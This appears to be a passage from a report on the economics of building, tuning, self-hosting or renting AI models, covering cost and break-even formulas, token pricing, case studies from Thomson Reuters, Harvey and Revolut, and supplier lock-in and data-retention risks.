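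Releasing several generations of a model proves that a firm can repeat the process, but not that every round was worth the money. The smaller version of Thomson gives a rough idea of how much training adds on a newer base. Chen and colleagues built it on Qwen3.6-35B, which is newer and much smaller than the base of the large version. Training raised its average on the legal tests by 2.5 points, from 72.7 to 75.2, about half the large model's gain of 5.1 points. Either the difference in size or the difference in age may explain the smaller gain.

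Programming contests offer separate support. OpenAI no longer needs o1-ioi's weights, but that model's method of choosing among many answers has proved useful elsewhere. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes similar software at Nvidia, which generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. With this software, the general model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, a first for an open-weight model.

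Some parts of a firm's work transfer to a new base more easily than others. The cleaned archive, the experts' rubrics, the held-out test and the simulated assignments don't depend on any particular model. A LoRA add-on works only with the weights it was trained with. Edits to a model's values, the learning rate and the proportion in which the team blends old and new weights are also specific to the base. Training pairs fall in between. The pairs that taught Thomson to search first corrected a bad habit of Qwen3.5, and a new base may have different ones.

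### How long seven months of progress lasts

Chen and colleagues say that their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading labs. They put the base model at the labs' November 2025 level and count to June 2026, when GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Thomson beat, came out. The estimate depends on the model used for comparison. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 still led Thomson overall. Thomson also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by half a point, but that model dates from February, so counting to its release would make the gain three months.

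Even the full seven months would not put a firm seven months ahead, because the base starts out behind and building takes time:

lead at launch = G − L − B

A firm's lead over the best outside models at launch, in months, is G − L − B. G is the number of months of general progress that the firm's training is worth, L is how many months the base model trailed the best outside models at its release, and B is the number of months from that release to the launch of the firm's model. Thomson's training was worth seven months, its base, Qwen3.5, was three months behind at release, and Thomson launched six months later. On this measure, Thomson launched about two months behind the best outside models (7 − 3 − 6 = −2). With the same training gain and base, a firm that needed only one month to rebuild would start three months ahead.

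From then on the firm loses a month every month. If it rebuilds every N months, its average position is

average lead = G − L − B − N/2

A firm that takes one month to build a model and builds a new one every six months is, on average, level with the best outside models. If it builds a new one once a year, it is on average three months behind. These calculations treat all progress as one quantity, but a firm's training may be worth far more than seven months of progress on its own tasks and far less on everything else. Still, the calculations suggest that a firm that wants to lead on quality has to rebuild at least twice a year. A firm that builds for lower cost or more control can rebuild less often.

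### What the reply depends on

Rebuilding depends on other companies continuing to publish strong weights. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by three or four months, but their developers have no obligation to keep releasing them. If they stopped, a firm could start each new model from its own previous one. Chen and colleagues expect later versions of Thomson to rely increasingly on earlier ones. They leave open whether the gains would build up over several rounds or the model would drift until the firm had to return to a fresh open-weight base. The firm would also have to produce for itself the general improvements that now come free with each new base.

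Rebuilding also has to be fast and affordable. Thomson's first round took three months, and Chen and colleagues believe the pipeline can run much faster now that it exists. The final training run lasted three weeks and used less than $450,000 of chip time. That figure excludes the trial runs, the repeat safety tests and the specialists who have to stay on between rounds.

The hardest condition to meet is that training must still improve the new base model. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Thomson on the legal tests without any further training. If Thomson Reuters had started from GLM-5.2, its training might have added several points or almost none, and only a trial could show which. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, argues that specialised pre-training becomes less valuable as general models improve. When ConfliBERT, a model for text about political conflict,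 was built, the best general alternative was BERT, which was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. Later general models were trained on far more text and cover much more of the specialist vocabulary. The guide recommends lightly tuning the latest general model instead of building a new specialist model every few years. This advice applies less well to a private archive, because conflict reporting is mostly public, but it does suggest reconsidering continued pre-training first. A firm that used it on its last model should test whether post-training alone is enough for the next.

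### When to retest, rebuild or retire

The firm should rerun its held-out test whenever a lab releases a model it might rent or a developer publishes weights it might use as a base. It should score the current in-house model, the new outside model and the newest open-weight model without extra training, using the same documents and harness for all three. Before a full rebuild, it can train the new base briefly on a small part of the data to see how much the training still adds.

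| What the retest shows | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The in-house model still leads by more than the agreed margin | Keeps it until the next release |
| The lead is below the margin, and a trial on a new base restores it | Rebuilds |
| The new base matches the in-house model without training | Switches to the new base, and trains it only if the trial adds enough |
| Quality is level, but the in-house model costs less to run | Keeps it while the saving covers the upkeep |
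| The lead is gone, and the trial does not restore it | Retires the model, rents, and keeps the data and tests |

Before it launches its first model, the firm should write down the margin, the budget for a rebuild and the number of failed retests it will accept. Once the lead disappears, a team that has spent months on the model can always point to a planned improvement that might win it back. A rule such as "retire after two major releases in a row below the margin" also protects a good model from one unlucky test. If the firm sends a small share of its requests to an outside model all along, it can switch without a new contract or new software.

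The test needs updating too. When outside models went from 60% to 90% on BigLaw Bench, the largest lead a specialist model could have fell from 40 points to 10. Harvey responded by adding harder tasks and more areas of law. Every year, a firm should add recent cases, drop those that every model gets right, and rescore all the models on the new version.

### A lead that shrinks over four quarters

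Suppose a bank trains a model to check loan agreements. It checks 50,000 a quarter, and each one it gets wrong costs $30 of staff time to fix, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth $15,000 a quarter. The in-house model costs $300,000 to build and gets 82% of agreements right. The best outside model, given the same documents, starts at 74% and then improves. For simplicity, both cost the same to run, although outside prices tend to fall.

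| Quarter | In-house model | Best outside model | Lead | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 74% | 8 points | $120,000 |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 5 points | $75,000 |
| 3 | 82% | 80% | 2 points | $30,000 |
| 4 | 82% | 82% | none | $0 |

If the bank had assumed the lead would stay at eight points, it would have expected to recover its money in two and a half quarters. Instead the lead brings in $225,000 in total, and the bank loses $75,000.

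A lead of d points that shrinks by r points a quarter lasts d ÷ r quarters and averages half its starting size, so its total value is roughly

value of one point per quarter × d² ÷ 2r

Because d is squared, doubling the initial lead makes it worth about four times as much. A firm that expects to be only two or three points ahead at launch should probably not build its own model for quality alone.

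Now suppose a stronger open-weight model appears during the second quarter. The bank already has its data and tests, so a rebuild costs $100,000, and the new version gets 86% right. The outside model keeps gaining two points a quarter. If the new version is ready for the third quarter, it leads by 6, 4 and then 2 points, worth $180,000. The old model would have earned $30,000 in that time, so the rebuild adds $150,000, more than it costs. If the new version is ready a quarter later, it leads by 4 and then 2 points, worth $90,000, and the bank loses $10,000 on the rebuild.

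The $300,000 the bank has already spent is irrelevant to this decision, but it counts in judging whether the project was worth starting. Even with the rebuild on time, the whole project earns $375,000 and costs $400,000. With twice as many agreements to check, it would have earned $750,000 at the same cost.

If a lead shrinks by three points a quarter and a rebuild takes a quarter, the bank has to start rebuilding while its lead is still three points above the smallest one it would accept. In the example, if the bank waited for the lead to drop below three points, it would start in the third quarter and get the new model in the fourth, too late to be worthwhile.

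## Working out the cost and the break-even volume

The loan-checking example assumes that the bank spends $300,000 on its model and pays the same to run it as to rent one. Real costs can be very different. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on its model. Running its own model can cost a firm anywhere from a tenth as much per token as renting one to several times as much, depending largely on how busy the firm keeps its chips.

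### Where the money goes

| Cost | What it covers | When the firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers and scientists who build and run the training software | Before launch and between rebuilds |
| Experts | People who write tasks and rubrics and compare answers | Before launch and whenever the tests need refreshing |
| Data work | Clearing rights, cleaning, removing duplicates, generating text | Mostly once |
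| Failed experiments | Wages and chip time for settings, mixtures and base models that the firm drops | Before every launch |
| Final run | Chip time for the training that produces the finished model | Once per model |
| Serving | Chips that run the model, busy or idle | Every hour the model is available |
| Upkeep | Monitoring, retesting and rebuilding on newer bases | Every year |
| Compliance | Licence checks, safety tests, security reviews, records for regulators | At launch and after each large change |

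The final training run gets the most attention but is often one of the smaller costs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developing Thomson cost about $40 million in total, of which the final run took less than $450,000, or about 1%. The rest paid for staff, other computing, experts and partner companies. Chen and colleagues don't break it down, but wages were probably a large part. Three dozen engineers at an assumed $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $14.4 million a year.

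Most of the $40 million bought research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse, and the company spent it over a much longer period than the three months of model development. If it builds four models with the same tools, each model's share is about $10 million plus the cost of its own training run. This calculation is fair only if the company builds the later models. Another firm might spend less, because Chen and colleagues have published the method and several failed versions, or more, if it lacks the search tools, tests and experts that Thomson Reuters already had.

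Building may also get cheaper. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that training an open-weight model to the level the best models recently reached now costs tens of millions of dollars, and expects this to fall towards $5 million by 2030. If so, a firm that waits would pay less to build but give up any savings from having its own model in the meantime.

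### What idle chips do to the cost of a token

A firm that rents a model by the token pays nothing when nobody uses it. A firm that runs its own model pays for the chips all night:

in-house cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates the cost of running a small tuned model with 8 billion weights on one A100 chip that rents for $2.50 an hour. At full speed the chip processes about 15,000 input tokens a second or generates about 3,000 output tokens, so a million tokens cost about 5 cents for input and 23 cents for output. That is roughly 65 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outside model it is compared with. But those speeds come from benchmarks in which the chip handles 64 requests at once. If the firm has only enough work to fill the chip for one hour in ten, each token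 costs ten times as much, and the tuned model is only about 6.5 times cheaper.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) measured how the rate of requests, or load, affects the cost of a token in 42 tests on H100 chips. At one request a second, the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million tokens, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 25 requests a second, it cost $0.87 on the same hardware. Across the set-ups tested, load alone changed the cost of a token by a factor of 17 to 36.

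Strong models also need a lot of hardware, even for a small office. In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the Belgian research centre imec tested self-hosted and rented models on 64 real coding tasks. A model small enough for a single chip solved about a third of them, while the best rented model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model matched the best rented one but needed a machine with eight B200 chips.

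The consultancy ML6 (2026) budgets $35,000 for serving a model of that class without backup hardware and $75,000 with it. These are presumably monthly figures, since eight B200s at about $5 an hour each, the rate implied by Thomson's final run, come to roughly $29,000 a month. The firm could instead rent the open-weight model from a company that hosts it for many customers. LLM Reference's *GLM-5.1 on Fireworks AI* lists such a model at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. With nine input tokens for every output token, the average price is $1.70 per million, so running the model itself for $35,000 a month saves the firm money only above about 20 billion tokens a month. ML6 advises firms that use less than 100 million tokens a month against running their own model to save money.

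Idle time is a bigger problem for a tuned model than for a popular unmodified one. A host can keep its chips busy by serving the same public weights to hundreds of customers, but only the firm itself uses its private weights. A LoRA add-on reduces the problem if the host can run many customers' add-ons on one shared copy of the base model.

Buying the chips doesn't necessarily lower a firm's costs. Memory prices have risen steeply, and Matsuoka calculates that a newcomer buying chips in 2026 has a full cost 3.2 times the running cost of an operator whose older chips are paid off. Some companies that sell tokens own such paid-off chips.

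### The break-even formula

Over whatever period the firm chooses, building pays when

tokens used × (outside price − in-house cost per token) + value of better results > build cost + upkeep

Suppose a firm spends $40 million to build a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run, while an outside model costs $5. Each million tokens processed in-house saves $4. If results are equally good, and leaving upkeep aside, the firm breaks even at 10 trillion tokens ($40 million ÷ $4 per million tokens), which is equivalent to reading about 39 million documents of 600 pages.

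If the firm uses 10 trillion tokens a year for three years and prices don't change, it saves $120 million. Building the model costs $40 million and upkeep costs $10 million a year, or $30 million in total, which leaves a net saving of $50 million.

Now suppose the outside price halves each year, to $2.50 and then $1.25, while the in-house cost stays at $1. The savings are $40 million in the first year, $15 million in the second and $2.5 million in the third, or $57.5 million altogether. After upkeep, $27.5 million remains, so the project loses $12.5 million on a $40 million build. Retiring the model after two years would cut the loss to $5 million, because in the third year upkeep costs four times what the model saves.

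The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the case with the halving price.

| Change | Saving on tokens over three years | Result after build and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| None | $57.5 million | Loses $12.5 million |
| Outside price stays at $5 | $120 million | Gains $50 million |
| In-house cost halves each year too | $70 million | Breaks even |
| Firm uses 20 trillion tokens a year | $115 million | Gains $45 million |
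| Firm uses 5 trillion tokens a year | $28.75 million | Loses $41.25 million |
| Outside price starts at $10 | $145 million | Gains $75 million |
| Outside price starts at $2.50 | $13.75 million | Loses $56.25 million |
| Build costs $10 million | $57.5 million | Gains $17.5 million |

Volume matters so much because the build and most of the upkeep cost the same however many tokens the firm uses. The row in which in-house costs also fall is perhaps the most realistic, since a firm can switch to better chips and more efficient open-weight models. Switching costs money, though, and the upkeep figure has to include that cost.

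A quality advantage could also make the base case break even, but it would have to be worth $12.5 million over the three years, or about $4.17 a task for a firm with a million tasks a year. The firm has to estimate what the advantage is worth from the held-out test and the cost of fixing a failure, and the advantage usually shrinks as outside models improve.

### What an outside token costs now

The $5 in the illustration is close to what a firm would pay for a strong model today if it used nine input tokens for each output token and got no discounts. The table gives list prices per million tokens.

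| Model | Input | Output | Average at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $11.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1 | $4 | $20 | $5.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.80 |
| GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, from a host | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.70 |

Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* gives the price of Sonnet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) lists the rates for Opus and the higher rates Google planned to charge for Gemini 4 Argon from December 1. In September, Actu Alt Plus calculated in *Anthropic affiche son nouveau Claude Opus 5.5 à 4 dollars* (2026) that 272,000 input tokens cost $2.72 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or $10 per million.

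Agents make these list prices misleading, because they raise the number of tokens and lower the average price at the same time. A chatbot reads a question and answers it. An agent works in steps, and at each step the harness sends the model the whole history so far, including every file it has opened. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth. Over n steps the total is

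2,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Over 50 steps, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total, about 25 times the length of the final history. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Matsuoka reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents use about fifteen times as many tokens per request as people do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, about 103 to one, when run through the company's index of benchmarks.

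Nearly all of that reading is text the model has already seen, and the labs store their partial calculations for it in a *cache* and charge much less to reuse them. For Fable 5.2 the discount is 98%, which brings the price of re-read input down from $8 to about 16 cents per million. The average price an agent pays is therefore

new input share × input price + re-read share × cache price + output share × output price

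Suppose 5% of an agent's tokens are new input, 94% are re-read from the cache and 1% are output. Ignoring the separate rate for writing to the cache, Fable 5.2 then costs about 95 cents per million tokens, less than a tenth of its average in the table. Sonnet 5.5 costs about 29 cents. Anthropic halved Sonnet's cache price to 10 cents per million tokens in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*).

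A firm that calculates its savings from the $8 list price will badly overstate them. If the outside model costs 95 cents and the in-house model 30 cents, the saving is 65 cents per million tokens, and a $40 million build breaks even at about 62 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

A change in the cache price alone can also shift the break-even volume. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of his own coding agent's logs and found that cache reads made up 67% of the bill for 8,002 steps with Claude Fable 5. In September Anthropic lowered that rate from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens, which would cut his bill for the same work by about half.

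Volume forecasts deserve the same suspicion. Matsuoka regards much of the extra reading as redundant and expects firms to cut it first when they economise. He cites surveys in which about 60% of large companies say they are already limiting AI spending, some after using up a year's budget in a few months. If a firm's forecast of 10 trillion tokens is based on wasteful agents, better harnesses could halve both the volume and the savings while getting the same work done. It is safer to forecast from the number of tasks and the tokens a well-designed agent would need for each.

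### How fast the price of a given quality falls

Assuming that prices halve each year may be conservative. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, and a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI of about thirteenfold. Stanford HAI found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell about 280-fold over two years, or nearly seventeenfold a year.

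These figures follow the cheapest model that reaches a set score. Prices fall more slowly for a firm that always rents the newest top model. Anthropic's most expensive generally available model cost $10 per million input tokens in September and $8 in November, a drop of 20%. Matsuoka sees prices at the top as sticky for this reason. In May 2026, output from the strongest models sold for $25 to $30 per million tokens, while output from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, sold for less than 20 cents.

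The fixed-quality price is usually the right comparison for an in-house model, because the model's quality stays fixed until the next rebuild. That price can fall even near the top of the range. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 at $10 for input and $50 for output. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described a model that matches Fable 5.1 on most work for $4 and $20. If Anthropic is right about the performance, a firm that had based its plan on Fable 5.1 saw the outside price in its formula fall 60% within a month.

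Prices for small models have fallen further. Rijo reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving at around 75%. It recommends the model for repetitive work such as summaries and classification, the same work for which most firms would consider a small tuned model.

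Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models limit what AI labs can charge even without winning many customers, because buyers could switch. A firm that rents a model therefore gets some of the benefit of open-weight models without running one, and saves less by building its own.

Prices don't only fall. Google's planned increase for Gemini 4 Argon ended an introductory offer, and contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Matsuoka. Dearer hardware raises the cost of serving a model in-house as well as the cost of renting one, so a firm can't assume that it gains when chips become scarce. (Sudden changes by a single supplier are a separate risk.)

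### Savings from the base and savings from training

The formula so far compares an in-house model with an outside one, but a firm can also run an open-weight model unmodified, on its own chips or a host's. In the illustration, if the unmodified base model also costs $1 per million tokens, the firm gets the whole $4 saving without spending $40 million. Training is then worth the money only if it gives better results or lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one.

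Harvey and Fireworks AI ran an experiment that separates the options fairly well. They took 100 assignments from Harvey's all-or-nothing legal benchmark. Fireworks AI's *Open-source agents with frontier advisors* (2026) gives the passes and the estimated running cost of all 100 tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks passed | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68 |
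| GPT-5.5 alone | 11 | $560 | $51 |
| GLM-5.1, unmodified | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| GLM-5.1, calling Opus 4.7 for advice | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6, unmodified | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6, tuned | 15 | $84 | $6 |

The tuned Kimi model passes one more task than Opus and costs $870 less, but the saving comes entirely from the cheaper base model. The unmodified Kimi model already costs $879 less than Opus. Training added $9 to the bill and four tasks to the score.

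To tune Kimi K2.6, the team ran it on the benchmark's tasks, kept the attempts that met the rubric's criteria, and trained the model to imitate them. This required no new work from lawyers. A separate run of reinforcement learning raised the average share of criteria met from 86.3% to 88.6%. The imitation method reached 87.6%, and Opus reached 91.1%.

The team gave GLM, the open model, a tool for consulting Opus when it was unsure. GLM used the tool less than once per task on average, usually while checking its work. Compared with GLM alone, this set-up brought six more passes for an extra $246, or $41 per additional pass. Using Opus for all the work brought two more passes than GLM alone for an extra $833.

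The costs in this experiment are much more certain than the scores. When Fireworks AI reran identical set-ups, the number of passes had a standard error of about 2.5, so the gap between two set-ups has a standard error of about 3.5. The tuned model's four-pass lead over its base is only slightly larger than one standard error and could easily be luck, and Opus and unmodified GLM are indistinguishable. A firm would need several hundred tasks to tell which model is better.

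Fireworks AI also estimated the costs, using its own prices for shared chips and the labs' list prices, which have since changed. The estimates leave out training, and a firm that served its tuned model on dedicated chips would also pay for idle hours.

If the four extra passes are real, their value depends on volume. Suppose a law firm has 50,000 such assignments a year and each additional pass saves $400 of a lawyer's time. Four more passes per hundred assignments would save $800,000 a year. That would repay a $500,000 tuning project in under eight months, but it would take 50 years to repay a project on Thomson's scale.

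Thomson has the same design and size as its base model, Qwen3.5, so a token should cost the same on either. It scores higher than Qwen3.5 but saves nothing on tokens. It may save on tokens compared with Claude Opus 4.8, but it scores slightly lower. A firm that added the token saving over Opus to the quality gain over Qwen would overstate the benefit of building, because Thomson doesn't have both advantages over either model. The firm should work out the formula separately against each alternative, and build only if the in-house model beats the best of them.

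The best alternative may well be a cheaper outside model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for programmers, cites figures from September 2026 showing that a typical agent run cost about 100 times as much on Claude Opus 5 as on GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek.

Training saves money when it lets a firm use a much smaller model. The 8-billion-weight model in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* costs little because it is small, and training made it good enough for the job. Harvey's small model for past client matters is a similar case.

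### Harvey's margins and Revolut's coding bill

Harvey's finances show how agents can raise costs for a company that rents its models. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June. Its direct costs therefore rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar it earned. Customers used Harvey's agents far more after the company improved them in March, and its token use rose twentyfold during the year. OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers for token use on top of their subscriptions.

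The margin became positive again after Harvey launched Tenet in August and made other changes to how it uses AI. Bloomberg's sources did not say how much each contributed, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances. The costs that Fireworks AI gives for Tenet suggest that Harvey could have had most of the saving by moving the same work to unmodified Kimi K3, which costs slightly less per task. Training may still have been necessary for the saving if lawyers would not have accepted the unmodified model's work. Harvey also continues to rent models, and Anthropic reminded investors, on a slide about startups that build their own models, that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks.

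Revolut trains its own models on customer transactions, but for coding it runs an unmodified open-weight model, GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own set of chips. Cornelißen's *Revolut hostet seine Coding-KI jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that the bank began with GLM-5.1 in April 2026 and has since moved to GLM-5.3. David Abitbol, who runs the bank's AI operations, gave figures in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026). Revolut uses 56 B200 chips for about 2,000 engineers, at an average of about 30 cents per million tokens, and spends around a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI. It keeps outside models for exceptional cases.

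The team tuned the software that serves the model. On the same 56 chips, this raised the number of requests handled per second by 76% and cut the wait for the first word of an answer from 14.26 seconds to 1.68. Abitbol advises firms to do this tuning before they buy more chips. He reserves memory for each request based on the length of the inputs engineers send, not the longest input the model can accept, so each chip can handle more requests at once.

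At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, Revolut's chips would cost about $2.5 million a year. At 30 cents per million tokens, that would correspond to about 8 trillion tokens a year. So 2,000 engineers using coding agents heavily could plausibly approach the 10 trillion tokens in the illustration, though most of those tokens would be cheap, re-read input.

Abitbol also says that when engineers had limited budgets for rented tokens, they saved the tokens for hard coding problems. On the company's own chips, an extra request costs almost nothing until the chips are full, so engineers began to hand over the routine work around the code as well. By Revolut's own measures, coding time improved by about 60% and the time from picking up a feature to merging it by about 70%, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the new model from other changes.

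Revolut's tenfold saving depends on its volume and on the bills it paid before. Anthropic has cut its cache prices repeatedly since April, and on the agent mix assumed above, Sonnet 5.5 now costs about 29 cents per million tokens, almost exactly what Revolut reports for its own chips. Revolut's real mix may be quite different, and GLM-5.3 may suit its engineers better than Sonnet. But a bank making the same switch today would have to compare its costs with December's prices, and might find that it could get most of the saving by buying from an outside lab.

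## Weighing the risks of depending on a supplier

A firm comparing the cost of building a model with the cost of renting one usually assumes that the outside lab will keep selling to it on known terms. In 2025 and 2026, customers lost access to leading models several times, sometimes within hours. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir also warned that businesses hand over their know-how whenever they use a lab's model. Both worries have some basis, but a firm can largely address them without training a model.

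### Hold-up and ownership

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that whether a firm makes something itself or buys it depends heavily on how much it must invest in dealing with one particular supplier. A firm buying an AI model can at first choose among several labs. Once it has written its prompts, tests and software around one lab's model, switching is expensive, and the lab can raise its price or tighten its terms without losing the customer. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

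The lab's power over price has a limit, which a firm can estimate:

largest yearly price rise = extra yearly cost of the next-best supplier + (switching cost ÷ years of use)

A supplier can raise its price by up to the extra cost of switching to a rival, including any loss of quality. Suppose a firm pays a lab $5 million a year. A rival's model would do the work equally well for $5.2 million a year, and moving to it would cost $1.6 million, spread over two years. The lab can raise the yearly bill by up to $1 million before the firm would save money by leaving. If the firm keeps its software ready to run on either model, so that moving costs only $200,000, the limit falls to $300,000.

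A lab that publishes a single price list can't easily raise prices only for customers who are locked in, and a general increase would put off new ones. Hold-up is more likely in privately negotiated contracts, and over matters other than price, such as how long the lab stores a customer's data. It is also more likely with a tuning service that doesn't let customers export the model weights. A customer that leaves such a service keeps its training examples but has to pay for the training again.

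In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why ownership matters even when two parties have a contract. No contract covers every event, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. A party that expects to bargain from a weak position later will therefore invest less now.

Suppose an insurer could spend $3 million on expert corrections that would make a tuned model worth $5 million more to it. If the insurer owns the weights, it keeps the $5 million, so it goes ahead. Now suppose a provider owns the weights, the contract doesn't cover renewal, and the corrections are useless elsewhere. The two sides then have to bargain over the $5 million when the contract ends. An even split would give the insurer $2.5 million, which is less than the corrections cost. The insurer therefore doesn't invest, even though the project would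 have produced a net gain of $2 million.

Renting general models makes sense because a lab spends far more on its model than any customer does, and would spend less if it had to give up control. A firm should try to own what its own spending creates. Much of this is tests, corrections and records of finished work, which the firm can own without owning the model's weights.

### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal of it

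Nadella is more concerned with knowledge than with prices. In his January interview at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he predicted that "the sovereignty of a firm" would become the year's most discussed topic. He meant a firm's ability to put its tacit knowledge, the things its staff know from experience, into the weights of a model it controls. He said a firm that can't do so has no sovereignty and is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere". He considered the location of the data centre the least important issue, since a customer can encrypt its data and hold the keys.

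In July he developed the argument in an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes at length. The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose an engineer has found a way to cut a factory's fuel use and wants to sell the idea. The factory's owner won't pay before learning what the idea is, and no longer needs to pay afterward. Patents partly solve the problem by letting inventors reveal an idea and still charge for its use.

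Nadella argues that AI customers give up knowledge as well as money, because they must reveal what they know to get good answers. He uses the word "exhaust" for what this leaves behind, which includes the prompts people write, the tools agents use and, above all, the corrections people make. A claims adjuster who corrects the same mistake 200 times has in effect written down a rule that the insurer never recorded. The lab can learn from this exhaust, but the customer finds out little about what the lab has learned. Nadella also objects that labs train on the public web and then restrict *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs.

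He wants each firm to keep its data, tests, records of use and tuned weights inside a boundary that nothing crosses without the firm's consent. He also asks firms to check whether they could keep working if any one model disappeared.

The comparison with Arrow is weaker than the title suggests. Arrow's buyer acquires the idea by hearing it, and no one can make him forget it. But a lab can process a correction without keeping it or training on it, and a contract can require this. Firms already share equally sensitive information with lawyers, auditors and consultants on that basis. As PPC Land points out, the essay doesn't measure how much value leaks or cite research that does.

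Some of Nadella's own remedies don't require a firm to train a model either. A firm can keep its tests and records, and stay ready to switch, while renting every model it uses. According to The Decoder, he wrote in an earlier essay that the real test is whether a company can replace its base model without losing the knowledge built on top. Knowledge in documents and tests is easier to keep through such a change than knowledge in weights.

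### Palantir's version, and who sells the remedy

Palantir's Alex Karp puts more emphasis on money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Karp accused the labs on CNBC of taking customers' data, processes and competitive edge while charging premium prices for tools that often don't earn back their cost. He said business customers were privately "livid". Palantir then published nine points on "AI sovereignty", including the slogan "data retention is your treasure". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agreed with Karp and called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly.

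Both companies sell what they recommend. Nolan notes that Microsoft offers private cloud environments and software for switching between models, and that Palantir promises its Foundry platform will let a firm use any model without exposing its secrets. Microsoft also gains indirectly. ProMarket compares models to personal computer hardware, which became cheap and interchangeable while the profits went to the operating system. If the same happens to models, labs lose their power over prices, and more of the money goes to cloud computing and the tools around the models.

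A firm that follows this advice inside one company's cloud may only replace one dependence with another. The Decoder says Microsoft is trying to tie businesses to Azure and its other tools. Microsoft's Copilot assistant also reads a company's email, files and chats, and The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* cites a 2024 survey in which about half of data chiefs had paused or restricted Copilot over similar fears. Investors have an interest too. Sequoia, for example, has a stake in Harvey. None of this makes the warning false, and readers can check part of it against the labs' contracts.

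### Whether labs train on business customers' data

The leading labs promise not to train on business customers' data without permission. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says customers must opt in first, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on such data without explicit permission and never will. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, the Anthropic contract that took effect in June 2025 lets customers keep their rights to what they submit and own the answers, and bars Anthropic from training on either. Nadella's essay offers no evidence that a lab has broken such a promise, though an outsider would find a breach hard to detect.

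The exceptions are narrow but relevant to his argument. PPC Land reports that Anthropic's documentation for one of its business connectors allows training when customers submit feedback or join a training programme. A correction that an adjuster types into a conversation would then be protected, but the same correction sent through a feedback button might not be. The commercial contract also excludes consumer accounts, so it does not cover a client's file that an employee pastes into a personal account.

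Even if a lab doesn't train on a customer's prompts, a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them while they are stored. Many businesses had therefore negotiated *zero data retention*, under which the lab deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Its reason was that some misuse, such as a cyberattack split across many accounts, can be detected only when software examines many requests together.

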